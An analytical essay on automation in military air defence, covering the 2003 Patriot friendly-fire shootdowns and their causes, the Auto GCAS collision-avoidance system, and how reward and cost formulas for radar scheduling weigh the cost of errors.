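Three days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar targeted a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

By then commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, and units began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but would not shoot until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

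On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 from central Iraq back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile too and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

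The officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was in effect an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying that it "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

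Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, but the summary does not explain how. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed on the nearby F/A-18. He knew the investigators and had worked on the Army's review, but this part of the account rests largely on his word. If he is right, the same interference may have produced the second battery's report, which would then not be independent support for the first.

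Patriot systems produced false missile tracks on other days too. Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with a Patriot unit during the war, found that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot screens as incoming missiles (CBS-11 News, 2004). In a news article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes a contractor's technician running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" at operators intent on their screens. Some of these errors therefore ended harmlessly, though nobody has published a count.

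An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre, on the grounds that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the reviews found

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls, the first of which was IFF. Its encrypted mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government Executive that joint tests had shown problems in telling friend from foe since the early 1990s. An Army briefing written soon after the war added another cause, jammed transponders, which had occurred in earlier tests when too many units challenged the same aircraft.

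The board was also concerned that Patriot batteries were isolated. People tended to assume that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software to do so did not exist. A battery could be "very much alone", able to talk only to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes barely able to do that.

Another cause was the operating method, which was largely automatic and relied on crews trained to trust the software. It was designed for heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there could have been millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

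Hawley instead counts mistakes as a share of engagements. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. The risk to any one friendly flight was thousands of times smaller. Both figures are fair. The risk per flight matters more to a pilot, but a crew about to fire would do well to remember the share of engagements that were mistakes.

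### How the Army got there

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had arrived at a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train. Their explanation starts decades before the war:

1. Designers automated what they could and left the remainder to the crew. Hawley's term is "undisciplined automation". Nobody paid much attention to what the leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them.
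2. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers pursued further technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, without curing the problem. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.
3. Word of the problem did not get into training or procedures. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.
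4. Apparent success against Scuds in 1991 hardened this belief into a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
5. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".
6. At war, crews accepted what the computer told them. Hawley identifies this as automation bias, an effect that psychologists have also studied in experiments.

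The early steps of the model are the best supported, because they rest on test reports and inquiry findings. The last step, automation bias, is more doubtful, at least for the Tornado. Automation bias means following a machine when other available evidence should have changed the decision, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any other evidence. Their data link was missing and the aircraft did not respond. They may well have trusted the computer too much, but a sceptical crew with the same information would have struggled to find a reason to overrule it. The model was also built after the fact from two accidents, without comparing these crews with others who had the same training and held fire. Hawley's 1992 warning counts in its favour, since he made the argument before the accidents.

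*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that a better Army culture would not have prevented the malfunction, which it attributes to poor contact between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Phantom tracks caused by interference look like an engineering problem, but the Tornado shootdown is harder to explain this way. McCarthy points out that even with the data link down, the crew could have typed in narrower missile criteria by hand if their headquarters had told them to. Someone would have had to know that the standard settings were too broad for Iraq and think to pass that on, but no new software would have been needed.

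### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft. Hawley's team wanted people to make the firing decisions and considered expertise equally important, meaning the ability to think through a confusing situation rather than follow a drill. The British planned to fit new IFF equipment to the whole Tornado GR4 fleet by mid-2007, and the RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

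*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the clearest fix to Patriot itself, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to explicitly consent before the battery engages a track. Like keeping a launcher on standby, this prevents unintended firing, but it also avoids the problem the command centre had on 2 April, when getting ready to fire and firing were the same action.

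The Army also tried a larger command post with a better view of the air battle. In a 2006 test of new software and the new post, Hawley found that lost tracks, mismatched tracks, broken network links and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". His team came under heavy pressure to approve the software anyway. Part of the trouble was that the Army's evaluators could require a repair plan from the managers responsible for the equipment, but not from the commands responsible for training.

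Training improved less than the equipment did. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated lessons built around difficult cases. Units could then buy the extra simulators, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, similarly found that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. His finding matters because most other published judgements on the reforms are by Hawley, who had proposed many of them.

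Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added another layer of oversight to firing decisions. Crews practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's labels. But training courses were not much longer, people still left their posts before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still happened when tests did not follow the script.

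### Was the automation justified?

The case for automating defense against ballistic missiles is strong. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large salvo. Nobody knew beforehand how many missiles Iraq would fire, and commanders feared chemical warheads. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, operators who had to think carefully about each one might have let several through.

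But the Army kept using that method in conditions it did not suit. Patriot engaged a missile about once every three days, while coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day. Within the first week of the war, commanders could see how busy the sky was, and the loss of the Tornado had shown them that the labels could be wrong. They responded by putting launchers on standby, which was sensible but left the automatic mode running.

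The two shootdowns point to different remedies. The crew that shot down the Tornado already decided whether to fire, so requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the aircraft, but narrower criteria or a working data link might have. White died because of an order that nobody meant as permission to fire. An explicit request for consent could have helped him, if only by giving the command centre a few more seconds, but it might still have failed because three groups of operators were by then convinced that the missile was real. Limiting automatic mode to ballistic missiles would not have protected White either, because the track was labelled as a ballistic missile.

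After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was also dangerous, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war and did no harm only because Iraq had no missiles left to fire.

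## What do automated sensing aids gain when they work?

A sensing aid can let a crew handle more contacts at once, warn them earlier, and free their attention for contacts that are hard to judge. The evidence that aids let crews handle more contacts is much better than the evidence that they free attention.

Software lets a crew follow many more tracks than it could by hand. An E-2 operator needs about three minutes to build one track manually, and the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado in 2003 were monitoring up to 50 tracks. No crew of that size could have kept that many current by hand. Software adds this capacity even when some tracks are mislabeled, as they were that night.

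Earlier warning depends partly on how well software allocates a radar's time. Lu and colleagues' neural network started tracks several seconds sooner than conventional methods, though only in simulation and with slow objects. Tests on real aircraft have begun. The US Air Force's X-62, a modified F-16, flew 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights using AI software and live data from an infrared sensor, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An infrared sensor emits nothing, so a jet can use one to search without revealing itself. But 27 test intercepts are too few to show that the software finds threats sooner than a pilot would.

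The argument about attention rests mostly on models. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) address the problem of crews facing shorter decision cycles, more data and more equipment to manage. They divided the time before a missile arrives among the steps of the defence and simulated the result. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, and software made them all in the high-stress one. The team left simulating simultaneous engagements, when crews most need help, to future work. A timing model can show how much time software saves, but not whether the crew would use it to examine the doubtful contacts.

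### Missiles and drones over the Red Sea and the Gulf

US warships began shooting down Houthi missiles and drones over the Red Sea in October 2023. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who led the Navy's surface forces, said the ships had fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months. The Houthis had not hit a US warship by then. McLane's figure is a count of shots, so it overstates the number of interceptions, and it presumably includes the two missiles USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets.

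By June 2026 the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, according to the head of their regional council, quoted in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). The United Arab Emirates said its air defences had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones in roughly the first month, up to 29 March (Emarat Al Youm, *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم*, 2026). Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days in 2003, so the Emirates faced about 46 times as many in a similar period.

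Automation must have contributed to this defence. Once a ballistic missile's motor burns out, its path is largely predictable, and software can calculate where it will land and where an interceptor could meet it. People cannot do these calculations in time for one missile, let alone a salvo. The Aegis system on most of the US warships can run the whole sequence from detection to firing, but the Navy has not published how often crews use it that way.

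It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the credit belongs to the software, because they combine its work with that of the crews, the interceptors, allied aircraft and early warning from elsewhere. "Dealt with" is also a looser term than "intercepted", and some attacks fail without the defenders' help. Two Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea, according to Pavithran (2026), in *UAE Defence Ministry*. The totals also leave out the defenders' mistakes, such as the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait. They are good evidence that heavily automated defences can cope with attacks on this scale, but a poor guide to how accurately those defences identify aircraft.

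### Software that takes the controls

The best-documented benefit comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter jets from hitting the ground. It goes further than a decision aid because it flies the aircraft for a few seconds without the pilot's approval.

Crashes in which pilots fly working aircraft into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Some pilots are disoriented in cloud or focused on a target. Others have passed out in a hard turn, which on average leaves them unconscious for 12 seconds and groggy for another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

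An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed, programme manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Auto GCAS works from a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off:

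1. Satellite and inertial navigation fix the aircraft's position on the map.
2. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to pull up.
4. As that path comes close to touching the profile, chevrons converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
5. If the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control.

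Using the recovery path works better than setting a minimum altitude because a jet in a steep, fast dive may need to start pulling up thousands of feet above the ground, while one in level flight can be safe at a few hundred.

The developers also had to decide how late the software should intervene. Pilots who flew test dives at the ground did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the software to take over when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, too late for a person to react but not for a computer. An alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up by then, so waiting that long prevents most false activations. Waiting seldom helps air defence crews in this way, because a friendly jet and a hostile one can look alike until it is too late to shoot.

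Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three design rules in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The software must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed what the jet or pilot can withstand, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation. Some accounts say "do not impede".
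3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing crashes ranks last among the system's rules because an unnecessary rescue can also kill. A jet that suddenly pulls up could hit the aircraft beside it. Nuisance activations could also lead pilots to turn the system off, and then it would save nobody. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a study of pilots' trust in which one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably be enough for pilots to do so. Because of this ranking, the software must let some crashes happen if the only escape would break a higher rule, though the developers expect few such cases. Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

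Developers spent much of their testing on the first two rules. Crews made 64 test flights with a similar system for the older F/A-18 Hornet, and spent 16 of them looking for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, quotes a squadron commander who wanted to be "absolutely certain it would not interfere with a mission". Pilots' attitudes changed as the Air Force system proved effective. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), an Air Force safety engineer says that pilots at first disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft, but later named friends the system might have saved.

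Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li point out. It also has an easier task than software that identifies aircraft, because terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas aircraft move and an enemy may try to deceive the software. Its record shows that pilots will accept software taking control under narrow, well-tested conditions, but not that a neural network could safely decide which aircraft are hostile.

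### Counting crashes that did not happen

By 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, which is the latest dated official count. The same figures appear in Hobbs and Li and in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), but it published no new total.

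An Air Force Safety Center official gave a higher figure of 15 people in 2022, even though the F-16 count was lower then. That figure included the pilots from three flights by F-22 stealth fighters, which Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes. Adding those pilots to the 2023 figure would make 16.

| F-22 flight | What happened | Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
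|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and the pilot recovered without further help | Save | Not counted |
| Alaska, 2020 | The software pulled a nearly inverted jet out of a dive | Save | Save |
| Pacific, 2021 | The software pulled the jet out of a 42-degree dive at about 800 mph | Save | Not counted |

All three pilots landed safely. The disagreement is over what would have happened without the software, which nobody could observe. In 2016 the jet was losing 9,400 feet a minute and was about ten seconds from the water, so the pilot might have noticed without the alert. In 2021 the jet was less than six seconds from the sea on its existing course, so the case that the software saved the pilot is stronger. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude and records less of the data that Lockheed Martin normally analyses, so its activations are harder to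 judge. The company that helped develop the software gives the lower count of saves, so a desire to promote the product does not explain the difference between the counts.

Good recordings can make it much clearer whether an aid prevented a loss. When an F-16 student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, the instructor saw the jet recover but did not know whether the student had woken up in time. The cockpit recording showed that the student was still unconscious when the software took over, less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground. Few prevented losses leave such clear evidence, whereas a disaster usually leaves wreckage and witnesses and leads to a report.

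Testing has the same problem. Defense Daily reported that Captain David Kindley, then the Navy's Super Hornet programme manager, said the system would not be difficult to fit but could be expensive to test, "because how do you test that you didn't fly ...".

Accident rates are better evidence than lists of saves, which do not account for flying hours. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found the same flaw in the study that had led the Air Force to halt work on Auto GCAS. After adding flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. Researchers could measure the software's benefit by comparing ground collisions per flying hour in F-16s with and without it. The lists of saves do suggest a large effect, since the Air Force had predicted ten lives saved over the F-16's remaining service and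 reached that number early. But some of the 13 pilots might have recovered by themselves.

### The cost of waiting

Auto GCAS was working by the early 1990s, according to Airman Magazine, but the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s only in September 2014. In the last two months of that year, two more F-16 pilots died in crashes of the kind it prevents. A pilot whom the system saved in the same period knew both of them and wrote that it might have prevented their deaths. The system was later credited with saving 13 pilots in about nine years. If those saves were genuine, each year of delay would have led to one or two deaths at that rate.

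Other fleets waited longer. The Navy and Marine Corps lost several F/A-18s between 2010 and 2016, and Congress called for safety improvements in its 2019 defence law. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that this request went largely unmet for years. The Navy now accepts that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". In 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to newer F/A-18s and their electronic-warfare version. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel signed a contract only this month to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

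Delays in installing Auto GCAS do not explain every loss. Taiwan approved the system for its F-16s in 2019, but completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028 because the jets' analogue flight computers need new hardware first, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). When one of the jets crashed into the sea in January 2026, public attention turned to the missing system. But the air force linked the accident to a main computer fault that removed the flight path from the pilot's display, according to Focus Taiwan's *Air Force cites computer malfunction as search continues for missing F-16V, pilot* (2026). Auto GCAS also needs reliable navigation data, so the same fault might have disabled it.

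Some delay is also worthwhile. If the Air Force had rushed out a version that interrupted pilots needlessly, they might have switched it off, as they did the earlier warnings. But waiting for a flawless system means accepting the crashes that happen in the meantime. In a hypothetical fleet that would lose four jets to ground collisions without an aid, an aid that prevents three of those crashes but causes one of its own reduces the losses to two. Investigators will examine in detail the crash the aid caused, while nobody can be sure which pilots it saved. The decision to use the aid should still depend on whether it does better than an unaided crew, as it does in this example.

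For air defence, the comparison has to include people outside the crew. With Auto GCAS, the pilot gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. An aid that protects a ship by labelling more contacts hostile shifts risk to friendly aircrews and airline passengers. Commanders can also limit how they use an aid, as they did in 2003 when they kept Patriot launchers on standby.

The right limits on automated systems depend on the threat. In 2003, Patriot units were ordered to ask permission before firing. A similar order in the Emirates in March 2026, when an average of about 14 ballistic missiles arrived each day, could have led to many deaths.

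## How is the cost of an error written into the software that directs sensors?

The developers of Auto GCAS could rank the harms they wanted to avoid in three short rules. A program that divides up a radar's time every few seconds needs a more exact method, because it must compare a slightly better track on one aircraft with a slightly better chance of finding another. To do this, it must score both on the same scale. Engineers call the score a reward, or a cost if lower is better. Anything they leave out of the formula has no effect on where the program points the radar.

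### Look, update, look again

*Optimal Policies Search for Sensor Management* (2009) models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, as most theoretical work does. In such a process, a decision-maker acts again and again, and the rewards depend on a true state of the world that the decision-maker never sees directly. For a radar, each round goes like this:

1. The program starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility. It might give a contact a 5 per cent chance of being hostile.
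2. It compares the available looks, such as a longer dwell on one track or a scan for new aircraft.
3. It chooses one, and the sensor returns a measurement that contains some error.
4. It combines the measurement with the old belief, using Bayes' rule, to get a new belief.
5. The round earns a reward, and the new belief becomes the starting point for the next round.

At some point somebody has to stop looking and act. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) compares this decision to a physician's choice between another test and a treatment that carries its own risk. The test may lead to a better choice, but it delays the treatment.

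Ideally the program would pick the sequence of looks with the highest expected total reward. That takes a great deal of computing, so many schedulers consider only the next look. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) notes that planning several steps ahead can improve the result but requires more computation.

### Three ways to score a look

One common score is the expected gain in information. Jones, García-Fernández and Blackman (2024), in *Non-myopic GOSPA-driven Gaussian Bernoulli Sensor Management*, describe it as a measure of how far the look should move the program's belief. For a contact that is either hostile (with probability p) or harmless, the usual version is:

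information gain = H(now) − average H(after the look)

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when the two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. This score is convenient because it can be calculated without knowing the mission. Langheim argues that this is also a weakness, since which information is most valuable usually depends on what the crew is trying to do. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* also objects that it is unclear what maximising information gain means in practice.

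A different approach is to state how accurate each track must be and score the chance of falling short:

shortfall = P( |estimate − true value| > tolerance )

*Estimation Procedures for Robust Sensor Control* (2013) uses this form, along with a priority that trades accuracy against time. The tolerance can depend on the task, since guiding a missile requires a more accurate track than monitoring distant traffic. But the formula counts an error just outside the tolerance the same as an enormous one, and it leaves out what happens afterwards.

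Risk-based methods start from the later decision. If the crew must label the contact hostile or harmless, they will choose the label with the smaller expected loss:

expected loss = min( p · cost of a miss, (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm )

value of a look = expected loss now − average expected loss after the look

A sensor observation has value here only if its result could change what the crew does. In *Risk-Based Sensor Resource Management for Field of View Constrained Sensors*, Martin applies this idea to a sensor that cannot track every object at once, and penalizes misclassifying some kinds of object more heavily than others.

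Threat-based methods are similar. According to Langheim, Katsilieris (2015), in *Sensor Management for Surveillance and Tracking*, aimed to minimise the uncertainty in the threat that all the targets pose. *Optimal Threat-Based Radar Resource Management for Multitarget Joint Tracking and Classification* (Schöpe, Driessen and Yarovoy, 2022) bases its cost function on the variance of the threat, so that tracking and classifying an object can be treated as a single job. The variance is large when an object is both uncertain and potentially dangerous, so it directs the radar sensibly. But reducing the variance does not always reduce expected loss. If a crew would fire at a contact whatever the next look showed, they gain nothing from that look, however much it reduces the variance.

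### Two contacts

In this example, which uses invented figures, the radar has time to look at only one of two contacts. Contact A is as likely to be hostile as harmless, and a miss or a false alarm would cost 1. Contact B has only a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, but a miss would cost 100 and a false alarm 50.

| | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no look | 0.5 | 5 |
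| Information from a perfect look | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Loss saved by a perfect look | 0.5 | 5 |
| Information from a look that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Loss saved by one such look | 0.4 | 0 |
| Loss saved by two such looks | 0.4 | 3.6 |

If a look would identify either contact with certainty, a program that maximises information picks A, because A's identity is more uncertain. A program that minimises expected loss picks B. Without a look, the crew's best choice is to treat B as harmless, which carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5. Looking at B removes that expected loss and saves ten times as much as looking at A. A program with a target for tracking accuracy could pick either contact, or neither if both tracks were already within tolerance, because the target covers position and speed but not identity.

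The comparison changes when the look can be wrong. If a look at B is right 90 per cent of the time and reads "hostile", the chance that B is hostile rises from 5 to 32 per cent. At these costs, the crew should treat B as hostile only if that chance exceeds a third. They would therefore treat B as harmless whatever the look showed, so the look provides information but doesn't lower the expected cost of an error. A program that plans one look at a time would now choose A on either score.

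A program that plans two looks ahead would choose B again. Two "hostile" readings raise the chance to 81 per cent, enough to change the decision, and the pair of looks saves 3.6. The program needs the second look only if the first reads "hostile", which happens about one time in seven. This assumes that the errors in the two readings are independent. On USS Gettysburg, repeating an IFF challenge with the same faulty equipment would have added much less information.

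### Asking fighter crews what they need

Few people could assign a penalty to every gap in a radar picture. Langheim, an engineer, and Benedikt Petermeier, a psychologist, instead worked out what information was worth by asking German fighter aircrew about their tasks. They ran three studies on one type of mission, a sweep into hostile airspace to find and destroy enemy aircraft.

In the first study, 13 pilots and weapon systems officers filled in a questionnaire about nine tasks, such as assessing a threat or sorting the aircraft in a group. For each task, they stated the minimum accuracy they needed for quantities such as range, altitude and heading, and the accuracy that would fully satisfy them.

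For the second study, 17 aircrew watched 35 seconds of a simulated air battle, which then froze. They assigned tasks to each group of aircraft and rated how urgent each task was. They worked through 24 such scenes, which took them 51 hours in total.

The third study supplied the test data. A simulated radar divided its power at random, producing different pictures of the same scene, some with good tracks on one group and some with good tracks on another. Twenty-one aircrew compared the pictures in pairs and marked which they preferred and how strongly. The final data covered 201 pairs from four scenes.

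Langheim's model scores a radar picture at three levels. It begins with each measured quantity:

fulfilment = ½ · [ 1 − erf( (error − μ) / (σ√2) ) ]

Here μ is the average error that the aircrew would accept for that task and σ is the spread of their answers. If μ is 400 metres and σ is 100 metres, a track with a 400-metre error scores 0.5 and one with a 300-metre error scores 0.84. The score estimates the share of the aircrew who would be satisfied.

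For each task, the model averages these scores and multiplies the result by the share of the group's aircraft that the radar has detected. Averaging lets a very good heading make up for a useless range, which may not suit a pilot who needs both. Finally, the model adds up all the tasks:

value = Σ (0.83 · needs met + 0.17 · wants met) · e^(a · priority)

The constant a makes a task with priority 100 count 2.25 times as much as one with priority 75 and about 11 times as much as one with priority 25.

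The model chose the same picture as most of the aircrew in 93 per cent of the 201 pairs. It matched the majority in all 112 pairs where at least 18 of the 21 aircrew agreed. Individuals also tended to feel most certain about those pairs.

Langheim chose the model's two adjustable settings, the weight on wants and the premium for priority, using the same pairs that tested it. The settings made little difference, so this overlap is a less serious concern than it would normally be. On a score that gave more weight to pairs with stronger agreement, every combination Langheim tried got at least 0.89 out of 1, and the best got 0.99. One setting ignored the priority ratings altogether. The good match is therefore weak evidence that the model gives urgent tasks the right weight, which is where severity would matter most. It is also unclear how much worse a simpler score would have done, because Langheim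 leaves the comparison with existing reward functions to future work.

The model also assigns no value to searching, although finding a new aircraft can matter more than improving a track. It scores a single moment, so it doesn't account for information becoming outdated, and it includes no penalty for using the radar. Its most important gap is that none of the quantities it scores is the probability that a group has been identified correctly. The aircrew saw groups already marked as hostile or friendly, and the model leaves out the friendly ones. A scheduler could use the model to find which hostile group the pilot wants to know more about, but the model gives no reason to check whether that group is actually friendly.

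### Putting a price on radar time

Machine learning still needs a formula. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more reward, so the formula that sets the reward determines what the program learns.

Lu and colleagues' 2026 study, whose simulated radar appeared earlier, treats scheduling as a constrained decision process. Before each cycle, the network receives the recent tracking error of up to five objects and the time it gave each of them. It then chooses new dwell times. The reward is:

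reward = −Σ (weight · position variance) − β · undetected objects − λ · (share of time spent tracking − limit)

The last term keeps tracking from using up the whole cycle. Its multiplier, λ, is the dual variable, which acts as a price on tracking time. After each cycle the program adjusts it:

new λ = max( 0, λ + α · (share of time spent tracking − limit) )

An earlier version of the study, *Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025), set the limit on tracking at 90 per cent of the cycle and the step size α at 5,000. If tracking takes 95 per cent of the cycle, the penalty on tracking time rises by 250. If tracking stays below the limit, the penalty falls until it reaches zero. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the penalty doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

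The 2026 study compared the trained network with three conventional methods: dividing tracking time equally, giving more of it to distant objects, and solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. The table shows the average cost in thousands, so lower is better.

| Simulated test | Learned | Optimisation | By distance | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects equally important | 19.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 24.2 |
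| More weight near the radar or a protected site | 35.4 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| One object manoeuvring | 8.1 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Areas of heavy interference | 51.1 | 50.5 | 55.9 | 55.7 |

Optimisation did slightly better in three of the four tests, but it needs full knowledge of the surroundings and took 5.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.9 for the network. A simple rule of favouring distant objects came close to the network in two tests. Learning did not achieve the best scores overall, so the case for it is that it adapts with less prior information.

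*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called LIME to find out what such a network responds to. LIME makes many small changes to the network's inputs, records how the chosen dwell times change, and fits a linear formula to the results. The size of each coefficient shows how much that input mattered. Ordinary LIME changes each input separately, which can produce impossible situations, such as a distant object with a tiny tracking error. The adapted version uses a second network to keep the inputs consistent.

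At the moments the team examined, an object's dwell time depended most on its own tracking error in the previous cycle. The errors of other objects also affected it, so the network was making trade-offs between them. Each explanation took 1.7 seconds to produce, which fits within the 2.5-second radar cycle. The team says the explanations closely resembled the network's decisions, but their faithfulness is hard to judge because the average error is given as 1.95 with no unit. If the unit is seconds, the error is very large, since no dwell can exceed 2.5 seconds.

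This kind of explanation is also limited to ranking the inputs the network receives, none of which indicates whether an object is a missile, a friendly jet or an airliner. It can show that tracking error strongly influences the schedule, but a designer would have to notice independently that the network receives no information about identity.

### Lives, aircraft and square metres

Lu and colleagues' rewards do not include lives or aircraft. Their 2026 formula measures everything in square metres of position variance, including the penalty for failing to detect an object, β, which is set to 30,000. Leaving one object undetected for a cycle therefore carries the same penalty as tracking it with an uncertainty of about 120 metres in each direction. The team presents β as a setting to adjust for the situation and does not claim that it reflects the harm an undetected object could do.

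The software accounts for harm only through the weights it assigns to objects. In the test with a protected site, a tracked object has a weight of 1 until it comes within 10 kilometres of the radar or the site, when the weight jumps to 5. It rises to 10 at about 1.7 kilometres. A friendly jet returning to base gets the same weight as a missile on the same path. The weights apply only to objects the radar is already tracking, so an undetected object beside the protected site carries no greater penalty than one 20 kilometres away.

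Software closer to the decision to fire can have a similar gap. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) simulates an air defence system that ranks threats and assigns weapons without human intervention. The system chooses the assignment that maximises "target-value-destroyed", subject to limits on the number of weapons and targets. The formula has no term for friendly or civilian losses. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy bomber, destroying it would improve its score.

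A risk-based formula could include these losses, but somebody would have to decide how bad each is relative to the others, such as how many mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft are as bad as one missile getting through. They would not need to put a money value on a life, because doubling every loss in the formula doesn't change the choice of where to look.

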